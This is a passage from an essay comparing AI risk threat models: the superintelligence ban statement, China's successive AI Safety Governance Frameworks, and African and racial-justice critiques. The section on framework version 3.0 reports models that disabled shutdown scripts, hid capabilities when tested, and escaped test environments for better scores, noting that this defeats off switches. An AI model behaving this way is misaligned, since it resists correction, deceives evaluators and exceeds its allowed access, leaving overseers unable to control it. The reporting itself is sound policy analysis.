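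People can support the same rule for different reasons. A Catholic may want a human to make the final decision about a patient's care because machines have no conscience, and a lawyer may want it so that the patient has someone to sue. The Future of Life Institute reported that more than eight in ten of 1,004 likely American voters polled in February 2026 supported human oversight and wanted AI companies held accountable for harm. The institute was campaigning for these principles, and respondents chose between pairs of opposing statements without having to give anything up, so the figures probably overstate how firm the agreement is.

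Bernanos's fear is harder to test because, if people who depend on machines come to want nothing else, their contentment doesn't prove that they are fine. But if both complaints and contentment count as signs of damage, the claim can't be refuted. Researchers would need evidence beyond what users say about themselves, such as whether heavy users of companion chatbots lose more friends over several years than similar people who don't use them.

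### The superintelligence statement

Religious and conservative figures joined safety researchers most visibly on 22 October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, launched a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, defined as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that people can develop superintelligence safely and keep control of it, and until the public clearly supports developing it.

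The signatories came from groups that rarely work together. Besides Moore and Kim, they included the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that the Pope's AI adviser Paolo Benanti, Prince Harry and Meghan also signed, and discloses that the Future of Life Institute gives money to Transformer's publisher. The institute also lists seven former members of Congress from both parties and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

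The institute overstated public support. Its president, Max Tegmark, said that 95 percent of Americans didn't want a race to superintelligence. In the poll released with the statement, 5 percent supported the current unregulated development, and Tegmark seems to have counted everyone else as opposing the race. A smaller majority, 64 percent, thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable.

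### New names or a new threat model?

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* names no harm, so signatories had to agree only on a remedy. A short introduction above it lists concerns ranging from economic obsolescence and lost dignity to extinction. This list is longer than the one in the Center for AI Safety's 2023 letter, which was about extinction, but it doesn't explain how any of the harms would come about. Moore and Kim both warned about machines that people can't control, the same mechanism that safety researchers describe. Moore added that building them would be immoral, but the alliance's main contribution in October 2025 was more signatories.

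The *Pro-Human AI Declaration* changed more, setting out its own risk pathway from replaced companions and caregivers to concentrated power. Its principles cover childhood and family life as well as control of AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that its backers ranged from Bannon and Beck to Bernie Sanders and Ralph Nader, and that these new allies don't necessarily share the safety movement's most extreme fears. In March 2026, Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, directed state agencies to work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against large-scale catastrophe, on training for crisis counsellors and a statewide form for reporting harm from AI companion apps.

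The two sides would probably disagree about the ban if engineers learned to control superintelligence. Scientists who signed because nobody can yet control it would have much less reason to keep the ban. A Catholic who objects to machines replacing teachers, nurses and friends would object just as much to controllable ones. Under the October statement, the only remaining condition for lifting the ban would then be public agreement.

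## China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0: a state's threat model

China's government can turn its own account of AI's risks into rules, whereas the signatories of the superintelligence statement could only ask governments to act. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which polices online content and is also the main AI regulator, has overseen three versions of an *AI Safety Governance Framework* since 2024. Version 2.0, from September 2025, covers nearly thirty risks, from invented facts to machines that escape human control.

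### Who wrote it and what force it has

China's national computer emergency response centre, CNCERT, led the drafting of version 2.0 with research institutes and companies, according to the official announcement translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. The framework is a technical document of TC260, the committee that writes many of China's AI standards. Sheehan and Singer (2025) point out in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that both bodies sit under the CAC. The framework's acknowledgements also name leading laboratories, universities and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei.

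Both lead bodies specialise in computer security, and the framework pairs risks with technical countermeasures, much as a security bulletin describes a flaw and then the patch. This works well for a poisoned data set, which engineers can clean, but much less well for mass unemployment.

The framework is not legally binding, but TC260 moves quickly from guidance to standards. Four months after version 1.0 came out, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to implement it. Some of these, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force by October 2025. Ten days after version 2.0 came out, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading risks. Sheehan and Singer compare the framework with the voluntary guidance of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, but expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster.

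### One word for safety and security

Framework 2.0 sorts risks by where they come from. Inherent risks are faults in the technology, such as a model's tendency to invent facts. Application risks arise when people use AI carelessly or maliciously, for instance to automate a cyberattack. Derivative risks are wider effects on society and the environment, such as lost jobs and heavy demand for electricity.

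SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes the derivative category as new in version 2.0 (*TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*), while Geopolitechs counts it in version 1.0 as well. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) supports SESEC's account, since it has only the first two categories and lists runaway AI and changes to work under the ethics of using AI. Most of the framework's entries are too brief to be threat models. They name a harm and sometimes a culprit, but few explain how the harm would come about.

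The mixture looks odd in English partly because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. On the cover of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), it is translated as "Cybersecurity" in the committee's English name and "Safety" in the document's title. A model that hides its abilities, a leaked state secret and a foreign ban on chip sales are all threats to *anquan*. Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, argues that the word makes it harder to separate risks from advanced AI, public safety and the security of the regime. But German *Sicherheit* has the same double meaning, and German engineers still distinguish protection against malfunctions from protection against intruders. The word makes a mixed list easy to write, but the drafters still chose what to include.

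### What changed between versions 1.0 and 2.0

| | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | AI changes "traditional views on employment, fertility, and education" | Labour loses value and demand for traditional labour falls sharply |
| Weapons knowledge | Non-experts could design and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons | Terrorists could also get the knowledge from AI that looks up documents |
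| Open models | Flaws in a base model pass to models built on it | Criminals could also train "malicious models" more easily |
| Emotional dependence | Not on the list | People come to depend on humanlike systems |
| Loss of control | AI might become self-aware and try to seize control | People must keep the final decision, with emergency switches for extreme situations |

The new entry on labour is close to Drago and Laine's claim that human work may lose its economic value. They fear that a state will neglect people it no longer needs, whereas TC260 worries that people who lose their jobs might disrupt public order. In version 1.0, TC260's stated concern was the "stable performance of traditional social order", which AI might upset by changing how people work, learn and have children.

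Version 2.0 changes the explanation of how AI creates weapons risks more than it changes the proposed countermeasures. It mentions retrieval, in which a system looks things up while it answers instead of relying on what it learned in training. Yet one of its countermeasures, repeated almost word for word from version 1.0, is to keep sensitive weapons data out of training. That would do little to stop a system from finding the same material in a database when somebody asks for it.

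Open models are awkward for the Chinese government because Chinese companies release so many of them. Anyone can download and retrain such a model, and the company that made it can't recall it. Sheehan and Singer describe version 2.0 as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of these risks, but find its remedy unsatisfying. The drafters recommend only assessing more thoroughly how flaws spread from one model to another, which would not stop a criminal from retraining a model.

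Concern about emotional dependence has gone furthest towards becoming law. China has banned AI partners for minors, while still encouraging companion services in principle, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The Vatican had raised much the same worry about lonely people and children, but it could only advise parents and teachers.

### Grading a companion chatbot

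Version 2.0 also introduced a scheme for grading risks by the setting in which people use a system, how intelligent the system is, and how widely people use it. SESEC translates the five grades as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. Sheehan and Singer call the scheme "relatively high-level", and regulators in each sector are meant to adapt it.

Emotional dependence on a companion app for teenagers is a risk in a sensitive setting, because children confide in the app when they are alone. The app isn't very intelligent, since it can hold a conversation but can't use other software, but its scale is enormous. The risk of losing control over a very capable model differs in both intelligence and scale if only a few dozen researchers use the model, inside the company that built it.

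Suppose a regulator scores each factor from 1 to 5 and matches the combined score to one of the five grades. The scores below and the two ways of combining them are invented.

| | Companion app | Unreleased model |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | 4 | 2 |
| Intelligence | 2 | 5 |
| Scale | 5 | 1 |
| Grade from the average | 3.7, major | 2.7, considerable |
| Grade from the highest score | 5, extremely serious | 5, extremely serious |

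The app gets a high grade either way. The unreleased model drops two grades if the regulator averages the scores, because hardly anyone uses it. But a model with few users could still copy itself out of a laboratory, and an executive could use exclusive access to the best AI to attempt a coup. The number of users is a good guide to the danger from rumours or unhealthy attachments, the kinds of harm an internet regulator knows best. To catch the laboratory case, the regulator would have to let a high score for intelligence override the other two scores.

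### Social order comes first

Sheehan and Singer note that the main aim of China's binding AI rules so far has been to control politically sensitive content. Privacy, discrimination and labour have been secondary concerns. In version 1.0 of the framework, TC260 lists threats to "ideological security" and the use of AI for "cognitive warfare", in which fake news and automated accounts shape what the public believes.

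Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, described this pathway more fully in a September 2026 essay for a magazine affiliated with the CAC. JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), a summary on a Chinese financial news site, lists Chen's six dangers in his order, with political security first. In his account, hostile groups use AI to produce rumours cheaply and in bulk, then spread them through automated accounts to set people against one another. Lee adds Chen's example of a convincing fake about a senior leader that spreads quickly and sets off unrest. The actors and steps are clear, and none of the steps needs AI more advanced than what people already have. Chen counted more than 500 million users of AI products in China by June 2026.

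Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues worry about the same technology when they describe the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire. They fear that voters will lose the ability to judge and correct their government, while Chen is concerned with harm to the political system and its ideology. The difference matters because a true report of corruption can cause unrest as easily as a forged video can, so a government that measures harm by unrest has a reason to suppress both.

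Chen's other five dangers are cyberattacks, theft of secrets, foreign monopolies over technology, strain on the way society is governed, and a new kind of warfare. Loss of control isn't one of the six. Chen wants stronger party leadership, closer monitoring and more home-grown technology, according to Lee, and does not ask anyone to slow down. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) describes the essay as a call to quickly build a comprehensive risk control system.

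### The state as a source of danger

In version 1.0, TC260 warns that government officials might paste confidential work into a chatbot, and that "certain countries" might cut off China's supply of chips and software. It also warns that somebody could use AI to sort people by behaviour, status and personality and then discriminate against them, but it doesn't specify who. A reader in the liberal tradition would think at once of the police, but no entry in the list describes the Chinese state using AI against its own citizens.

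Bullock and colleagues fear both a state that is too weak and one that is too strong. The Chinese framework covers only the first risk, and a committee that works for the CAC was unlikely to include the second. The framework's remedies can make the second risk worse, because better monitoring of rumours also makes it easier to monitor critics.

The same gap affects the entries on loss of control. Sheehan and Singer write that the party fears AI could escape human control, "and therefore the party's", and Lee asks whose control President Xi Jinping has in mind when he calls for human control of AI. In Forethought's coup scenario, the plotter's army of machines obeys a human throughout, so it would meet the requirement that humans make the final decision. Even a loyal party member might want a rule against such a coup, because the plotter would first remove the country's present leaders.

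Lee works for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank with an interest in competition with China, and may be more likely than most to see a motive of political control. But anyone can check the order of Chen's list and the wording of version 1.0.

### Disagreement over loss of control

Chinese experts disagree about how urgent the risk of losing control of AI is. Much of what outsiders know about the debate comes from *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. The scientist Zeng Yi and a Cambridge scholar led a report that warned of a risk to human survival, and Andrew Yao, one of China's best-known computer scientists, signed the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence. In an official explainer, Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, called the attention to extreme risks one of the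 most important changes in version 2.0.

By contrast, a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that very advanced AI might escape control but ranked this a medium-to-low priority for government because it was unlikely to happen soon (reported in AI Safety in China, issue 24). Low likelihood alone is a weak reason, because a government also has to consider how bad the event would be and how long it would take to prepare. The think tank made its judgment before the 2026 incidents at OpenAI and in the British hacking exercise.

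TC260 itself has been inconsistent. Version 2.0 recommended emergency switches for a runaway system. A week later, the committee published guidelines on responding to AI emergencies, but AI Safety in China found that they didn't explicitly address risks from the most advanced systems.

By February 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, had a benchmark that tests models for loss of control. This suggests that CAICT considers the danger real, though it may still rank it fairly low. CAICT also has a practical interest in safety. In the preface to its 2026 report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, it argues that industry can grow sustainably only with a "safety core" inside the "flywheel" of development. Ding Xuexiang, one of China's seven top leaders, made the same point at Davos when he said that a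 driver needs working brakes to accelerate with confidence (AI Safety in China).

The people who worry most about advanced AI have less power than those who worry about order or growth. According to Lee, the security ministry and the CAC favour control, while the planning and industry ministries favour speed. The science ministry, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and some academics form a smaller group concerned with extreme risks. The division isn't strict, since the industry ministry helped issue the labelling rules and the CAC supervises TC260. Still, the difference in power affects companies. A Chinese developer can lose its business this year for letting a chatbot discuss a forbidden subject, but it is unlikely to be punished soon for neglecting a possible catastrophe.

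Concordia AI, which published the 2026 edition of its report *State of AI Safety in China* in July, also tests advanced models itself. In May it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August its risk scores had risen severalfold, and several models had crossed a key threshold.

### What version 3.0 added

TC260 released version 3.0 of the framework on 14 September 2026. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names a cyberspace research academy and the CAC's centre for data and technology among the bodies that worked on it. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar, said in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that version 3.0 isn't mandatory either, but that regulators may use it as a benchmark when supervising companies.

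Loss of control remains prominent. Preventing it is one of the five governing principles, as it was in version 2.0. Under another principle, the authorities are to act promptly on risks to human survival. The same passage in version 1.0 didn't mention those risks. The preface warns that AI has begun to improve itself at an accelerating rate, and that people may not be able to foresee or control where this leads. TC260 also promises to study common rules for catastrophic risks, and includes a separate appendix on risk management for AI agents.

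The most striking addition is a box of reported incidents. Some models, told to shut down, edited or disabled the shutdown script and kept working. Some noticed they were being tested and hid what they could do. Others broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to get a better score. These reports weaken the case for version 2.0's main remedy, a one-click off switch, because a system that can rewrite the switch can stop it from working.

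China still puts growth first. TC260 calls innovation in AI the "first priority", as it did in 2024, and the government wants the use of AI agents and smart devices to pass 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. TC260 also says that users can strip the safety features out of open models, and that closed models follow rules that a single company designs in secret and outsiders can't easily audit. Both criticisms are fair, though the second applies mostly to China's American competitors.

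On the day version 3.0 came out, China's foreign ministry attacked a proposal from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a coordinated slowdown. Lee reports that the ministry called it "fearmongering" and that state media called it a "Cold War playbook". In *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, Lim (2026) argues that Beijing wants an equal part in setting the standards. This explains the reaction better than the view that the framework is for show. Amodei had described the race as one between democracies and authoritarian states, and officials of an authoritarian state could share the fear of runaway AI and still reject a plan framed that way. Later that month Xi and President Trump agreed to set up talks on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, but they did not agree to a slowdown.

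### Shared evidence or borrowed ideas?

Much of the Chinese list would be familiar to officials in Washington or Brussels. Officials in different countries may have reached the same view from the same evidence, or Chinese officials may have taken the ideas from foreign scientists and diplomats.

In 2024 TC260 warned that AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans. Hardly any real system had done any of this, and the passage reads like a summary of the classic misaligned-agent scenario. In 2025 Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* found no established definition of AI "loss of control" in Chinese writing. The danger was on an official list before Chinese scholars had agreed on a definition, which is hard to explain unless TC260 borrowed the idea.

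The idea could have spread through many channels. Chinese scientists have signed international statements on extinction and helped with the International AI Safety Report. TC260 wrote version 1.0 partly to carry out China's diplomatic initiative on AI governance and published it in both English and Chinese. One expert told China Daily that version 2.0 brought the country further into line with international norms. A government that wants an equal say in global standards has good reason to use other governments' vocabulary. But diplomacy can't be the main purpose. Sheehan and Singer note that TC260 released version 2.0 at a domestic cybersecurity event, a week before the UN General Assembly, which would have offered a much larger foreign audience. They also note that the framework's main effect has been on Chinese standards.

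By 2026 evidence had more influence on the framework. Version 1.0 listed this risk last under ethics, as speculation. Version 3.0 treats it partly as a fault in the models themselves and gives examples. That entry includes unauthorised access and deceiving testers, but not self-awareness. Drafters who were only copying a foreign list would have had little reason to make these changes.

But much of the evidence is also foreign. Chen's examples of dangerous hacking tools are Anthropic's Mythos and a model from OpenAI, and TC260 cites industry reports for the incidents it describes. For a reader who already knows about those incidents, Beijing's concern is therefore not independent evidence. Concordia AI's tests and the CAICT benchmark are closer to being independent. DeepSeek, one of China's leading developers, reportedly tests its own models for extreme risks but doesn't publish the results.

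## Race, colonial history and dependence: African and racial-justice accounts

Most African governments have to regulate AI systems that foreign companies build, whereas China's government regulates a largely domestic industry. Several African threat models start from this difference. Other writers start from race or colonial history, which leads them to ask whose losses count as a catastrophe.

### What African governments want from AI

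In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) studied how African governments present AI in public. They read 35 speeches, press releases and statements from ten countries and the African Union, issued between 2023 and 2026, and the AI strategies of thirteen countries and the Union. They rated the material by hand because the collection was too small and varied for software to sort reliably.

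They distinguish proximate safety from structural safety. Proximate safety covers near-term risks from systems already in use, such as disinformation, surveillance, biased decisions and cybercrime. Structural safety covers slower and harder problems: a few states or companies could gain too much power, voters could lose the ability to hold governments to account, or advanced systems could pursue goals that harm people. The term "structural" follows Zwetsloot and Dafoe, although under their definitions a system with harmful goals would count as an accident risk.

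All fourteen strategies emphasise development. Nigeria's government connects AI to its goal of a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda's wants the country to become the continent's AI hub. Iluobe and Selvan rated two strategies high on safety (Nigeria's and Morocco's), six low and six in between. Politicians can be more enthusiastic than their own strategies. Ethiopia's strategy got a medium-to-high rating for safety, but the country's leaders' public statements got a low one, and the prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said that "our slumber worries me more than AI".

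Governments that discuss safety mostly focus on proximate risks. Iluobe and Selvan found little sustained attention to concentrated power, dependence on foreign technology or the most advanced systems. But their idea of a structural risk comes largely from writers such as Carlsmith and Davidson, and they thank people at an effective altruism conference for inspiration. Kenya's strategy lists "data colonialism" and the power of platforms as problems. These look at least as structural as proximate, and researchers who had started from Kenya's concerns might have given the strategy more credit.

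Iluobe and Selvan argue that proximate and structural risks need different institutions. A parliament can ban fake recordings of candidates and make companies protect personal data, but it can't stop a foreign company from becoming too powerful or releasing a system that escapes control, and the effects of both cross borders. Contracts and infrastructure are also hard to undo once in place. They therefore want African governments to help write international rules, but only one African country belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes. In *Priorities for Africa*, Tombe and Kilungu instead emphasize the need for stronger regional and national responses, arguing that global governance alone is insufficient. The two positions are compatible, since someone still has to enforce international rules within African countries.

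The Nigerian businessman Tony Elumelu has said that Africa shouldn't even talk about AI while it lacks electricity. Iluobe and Selvan answer that disinformation and surveillance have already arrived, and that dependence on foreign systems grows while governments wait.

### How dependence could lead to harm

The dependence pathway begins with a shortage of computing power. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) reports that Africa hosts less than 1 percent of the world's supercomputers and about 2 percent of its data centres. The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel warns the window to govern the* (2026) reports that two countries hold roughly 90 percent of the computing power behind the leading AI systems. An African hospital or ministry that wants advanced AI therefore usually rents it from abroad. Foreign companies are building more capacity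 in Africa. Huawei plans to invest $430 million in data centres there, and Microsoft and its partner G42 announced a $1 billion programme in Kenya. But the owners can still decide who uses this capacity and at what price.

African countries also supply data and cheap labour to the companies that sell them AI. Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, describes Kenyans as the underpaid workforce behind AI training, content moderation and sex chatbots, and reports that a Data Labelers Association is fighting back. Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026) summarises a February 2026 roundtable at which Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, warned of systems that extract African data while the value accumulates elsewhere. If most of the profit stays abroad, African firms and governments have less to spend on computers and engineers, so they remain dependent.

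This leaves them with little power to inspect a system or refuse it. AI safety institutes can test many leading models only because companies voluntarily give them access. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Orembo (2026) points out that very few countries in the Global South belong to their network. Orembo, who works for Research ICT Africa and is helping to draft Kenya's AI policy, distinguishes model risks, such as a system's ability to deceive people, from deployment risks, which depend on who uses the system and where. A model that passes every laboratory test can still do harm in a country where nobody can appeal against its decisions.

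In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million plan to bring AI tools to 1,000 clinics in Rwanda and other African countries, an average of $50,000 each. Only 40 percent of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity, and the region has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, against the 4.45 that the World Health Organization considers necessary. In *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations*, Ireri, Abungu and colleagues (2026) use these figures to argue that tests in well-equipped hospitals are a poor guide to how AI will perform in such clinics. Orembo cites a UN scientific panel's example of software that translated "antibiotics" as "insecticides". A clinic with too few nurses may gain a lot from AI, but it has fewer people to notice a mistake like that.

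In the last step, a supplier abroad may raise its prices, drop a language or withdraw, on its own or because a foreign government orders it to. In 2026 the US government temporarily restricted access to advanced models, which led to calls in India for more home-grown AI.

### Sama in Nairobi

Sama, formerly Samasource, employed people in Nairobi to label data and moderate content for companies including Meta and OpenAI. It once said that its workers' incomes quadrupled after four years, but *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit* (Vota, 2026) questions that claim. In April 2026 Sama announced that it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi because a contract with Meta had ended. It had tried and failed to keep the work, according to *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (Capital FM, 2026). By November it was closing, and *Former Meta and OpenAI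 Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that it was selling its assets.

Any outsourcing firm can lose a big client, and a call centre could have cut 1,108 jobs for the same reason in 1995. AI makes such job losses more likely to be permanent, because the systems that outsourced workers help train can take over similar work. Segun and colleagues give the example of MTN, an African telecoms company whose chatbot now handles customers' questions and has affected the number of call-centre staff.

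The lawsuits suggest that workers are not entirely powerless. Nabiswa reports in *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour* that more than a hundred former workers are seeking accountability for what they call exploitative conditions. A Kenyan court can make an employer pay for how it treated workers, but has no power to make a Californian client renew a contract.

Replacing foreign systems with African ones would not remove every danger. Segun and colleagues also worry about African governments. Uganda's police say facial recognition cameras helped them track down more than 836 suspects, and activists fear the police will use the cameras against the opposition. Owning the whole system would make a government less dependent on Huawei but would not make its critics safer.

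### Whose harm counts as a safety problem?

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), written with Serena Oduro, is about racism against Black people worldwide. Silva works in Brazil and Oduro at the Data & Society Research Institute in New York. They take their main idea from Sylvia Wynter, a scholar of Black studies, who argues that modern Western thought treats the prosperous white man as if he represented all human beings. In her account, Western thought defined him partly by contrast with Black and Indigenous people, whom it ranked as less than human, and this ranking served to justify slavery and colonialism.

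Silva and Oduro apply this to AI safety. They argue that researchers who warn about a threat to humanity mean one that would reach the people Wynter describes as standing for everyone. If an algorithm denies Black patients treatment, researchers call it bias and leave it to the ethics community. Silva and Oduro also cite Gebru and Torres's claim that the field has roots in eugenics. They tested their own argument, stating beforehand which results would count against it.

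Researchers used a language model to sort the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers grew from 0.5 percent of the total to 6.4 percent and overtook ethics papers.

| | Safety papers (2,182) | Ethics papers (4,226) |
|---|---|---|
| Mention harm to people or social groups | 11% | 78% |
| Rely on automated metrics | 94% | 69% |
| Include studies of people | 1% | 11% |
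| Use evidence from deployed systems | 1% | 5% |
| Name Black or African-diaspora communities | 0 papers | 77 papers |

Only eight safety papers mentioned race, six of them in passing. Of 254 papers that focused on race, three described harm in safety terms.

Some of this follows from the definitions, because the model had instructions to class a paper on social bias as ethics unless it was mainly about the safety of advanced systems. The safety group was therefore bound to contain few papers on race. Silva and Oduro acknowledge this and rely on other measures, such as the words that authors use for racial harm. Their most telling examples are studies that found that safety measures such as toxicity filters, hate-speech detectors and alignment training harm some racial minorities, especially speakers of African American English. A filter that mistakes a dialect for abuse silences the people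 who speak it. Yet the papers were framed as ethics, so a safety researcher who builds such filters might never come across them.

The same data cast some doubt on the idea that safety researchers neglect race because they are preoccupied with catastrophe. Only 28 of the 2,182 papers were about controlling AI systems, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological weapons. Almost three quarters were about how models work inside, how to attack them or how to train them to behave. Most safety abstracts don't mention harm to anyone. Wynter's theory could explain this omission, but so could the high cost of studying people, which Bo and colleagues' interviewees described. This count, like Roytburg and Miller's, leaves out company reports and forum posts, where much of the work on catastrophe appears.

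Silva and Oduro's complaint about companies doesn't depend on the count. Leading developers publish frameworks that commit them to act when a model reaches a certain level of danger. Most set such levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, but not for a model that systematically disadvantages Black people looking for a home or a job. These frameworks can therefore delay a release because of a hypothetical weapon but not because of discrimination that is already happening. NVIDIA and Cohere are exceptions. NVIDIA's framework includes "unlawful discrimination at scale" and sends such cases to an ethics committee.

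A company could reply that discrimination is already illegal in many countries and that its other policies deal with it. That is a reasonable answer where victims can find out what happened and sue, but Orembo objects that safety rules tend to assume working courts, strong data-protection authorities and a press able to expose failures, and many countries that import AI don't have them.

### Colonialism as a precedent for everyone

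Segun and colleagues use colonial history to explain why Africa should protect its independence from foreign powers. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Carvalho uses it to predict what could happen to rich countries too. Carvalho examines a tail risk, an unlikely but extreme outcome, in which artificial general intelligence concentrates the world economy in a few hands, elites who no longer need workers abandon democracy, and people become less capable.

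The most original part is the argument that machines could overtake people partly because people lose capability. If a program improves from beating half of human coders to beating 85 percent of them, as one Google DeepMind system did, a student who reads about it may decide that learning to code is pointless. If enough students agree, the same program might beat 95 percent of the next generation without getting any better. Employers would then replace more people, and children would learn less because they would grow up around fewer adults with skilled jobs.

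Economists usually compare AI with the industrial revolution, in which displaced workers could move to tasks that needed more thought. Carvalho thinks the closest precedent may be what colonialism did to indigenous societies. Colonial governments took land and children, and attacked religious rituals, hunting, fishing and traditional political institutions. Young people lost the adults they would have learned from. Communities suffered from addiction and other problems, and their members struggled both to join the new economy and to keep the old one going.

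The comparison shows how much a society can lose when people stop passing on skills, which wage statistics from the industrial revolution would not show. But colonial governments did much of this damage on purpose and by force, whereas the students in Carvalho's example choose for themselves. So although the precedent is good evidence of what such a collapse is like, it is only weak evidence that competition from software would cause one.

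Carvalho's remedies are also mainly for rich countries. They include stronger competition policy, choosing some legislators by lot, and having "advanced nations" outside the United States develop their own AI. Kenya isn't one of those nations, although Carvalho's analysis suggests that poorer countries would be among the most exposed. AI companies could punish a country by cutting off its access, much as workers go on strike, and governments outside the United States would struggle to tax American AI companies. In the invented example of the intelligence curse, the government's revenue would fall from 100 to 30 if all the AI profits it taxed were abroad.

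Cheap models would help reduce dependence. Carvalho considers a future in which every country can run its own advanced AI at low cost, and thinks the Chinese company DeepSeek made that future more likely in January 2025. Africans can already download such models, though they still need computers and electricity to run them.

### Would a catastrophe fall on everyone?

In 2023 an interviewer asked Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute about present dangers such as biometric surveillance. He replied that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". Geoffrey Hinton said much the same when Rolling Stone asked about bias. Silva and Oduro quote both men and respond that whoever defines catastrophe decides which harms count as one.

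Tegmark is right that extinction would kill Black people and Africans along with everyone else. Some African researchers have worked on this danger for years. In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) considered what countries in the Global South could do about the risk that misaligned AI could cause serious damage worldwide. Extinction would be worse than discrimination, but how people should divide their effort between the two also depends on how likely extinction is and how much the work would reduce the risk.

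The reply is much weaker for disasters that humanity survives. Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025), in *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, expect advanced AI's risks to hit Africa disproportionately hard. Ireri and colleagues show how this could happen. Anthropic and OpenAI define a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The table compares the effect of a $200 billion loss in three countries.

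| | Annual output (GDP) | $200 billion as a share of GDP | 5 percent of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | $3.6 trillion | 6% | $180 billion |
| Kenya | $130 billion | about 150% | $6.5 billion |
| São Tomé and Príncipe | $822 million | over 24,000% | $41 million |

Kenya could lose a whole year's output without reaching the companies' financial threshold. Britain could cover a $200 billion loss by borrowing, but Kenya has about $10 billion in foreign reserves and might need an international bailout lasting decades. Some countries might not recover from such a disaster even if humanity as a whole did.

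Ireri and colleagues would instead count a loss of 5 percent of a country's GDP as severe. This works well for small economies, but in the United States the threshold would be well over a trillion dollars, so American testers would have to ignore disasters that they now count. Using whichever threshold is lower would avoid this.

They think the same kinds of misalignment exist everywhere but are more likely to show up in African conditions, because a system behaves less predictably when languages and situations differ from its training data. They compare this with the World Health Organization's malaria eradication campaign, which began in 1955. The disease was the same everywhere, but a strategy that worked in many regions failed in Africa, where health systems were weaker and far more people were exposed.

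African researchers also disagree with one another. Ireri and colleagues count a risk as severe only if the harm is sudden and would not have happened without AI, which excludes most of the dependence pathway. Orembo calls ordinary harms, such as credit software that shuts informal workers out of borrowing, "existential" because of their "slow violence". That is a very broad use of the word, since people can recover from being refused a loan. But a test that counts only sudden harms would miss a country's gradual loss of control over its clinics and banks.

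These papers agree in places, but they are less independent than they look. Cecil Abungu, Jonathan Shock and Stephanie Kasaon worked on both Segun's paper and Ireri's, and Shock also commented on Iluobe and Selvan's. Segun and colleagues found evidence of work on AI safety and reliability in only 11 of the 41 African countries that an international index assessed. Iluobe and Selvan left out some material because of language. These researchers are a small group, many with ties to Kenya, South Africa or British universities, and their views may not represent those of all 54 African countries.

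### The summit in New Delhi

Britain called the first of the international AI summits, in 2023, a "safety" summit. India named its February 2026 summit in New Delhi the AI Impact Summit. The Indian summit's seven official themes included safe and trusted AI, social inclusion, and wider access to computing and data, but none was specifically about extinction, race or the legacy of colonialism.

At the opening ceremony, UN secretary-general António Guterres (2026) called for a global AI fund and promoted the UN's new scientific panel, which he said would let all countries discuss AI "on an equal footing" whatever their technical capacity. A fund could pay for computers, and a panel could give a small health ministry better evidence about what it is buying, but neither would give the ministry a right to test a company's model or stop the company from withdrawing it.

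The panel presented its first findings in Geneva in July, at a UN meeting on AI governance. It reported that AI's risks fall disproportionately on the Global South, partly because the region depends on foreign technology. Orembo writes that the session on safety was mostly about making national rules compatible, without first settling what safety means. South Africa's delegate asked for rules that reflect conditions in developing countries, and Pakistan's complained that a small group of countries and companies was writing the standards.

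## Which risks reach official and company lists

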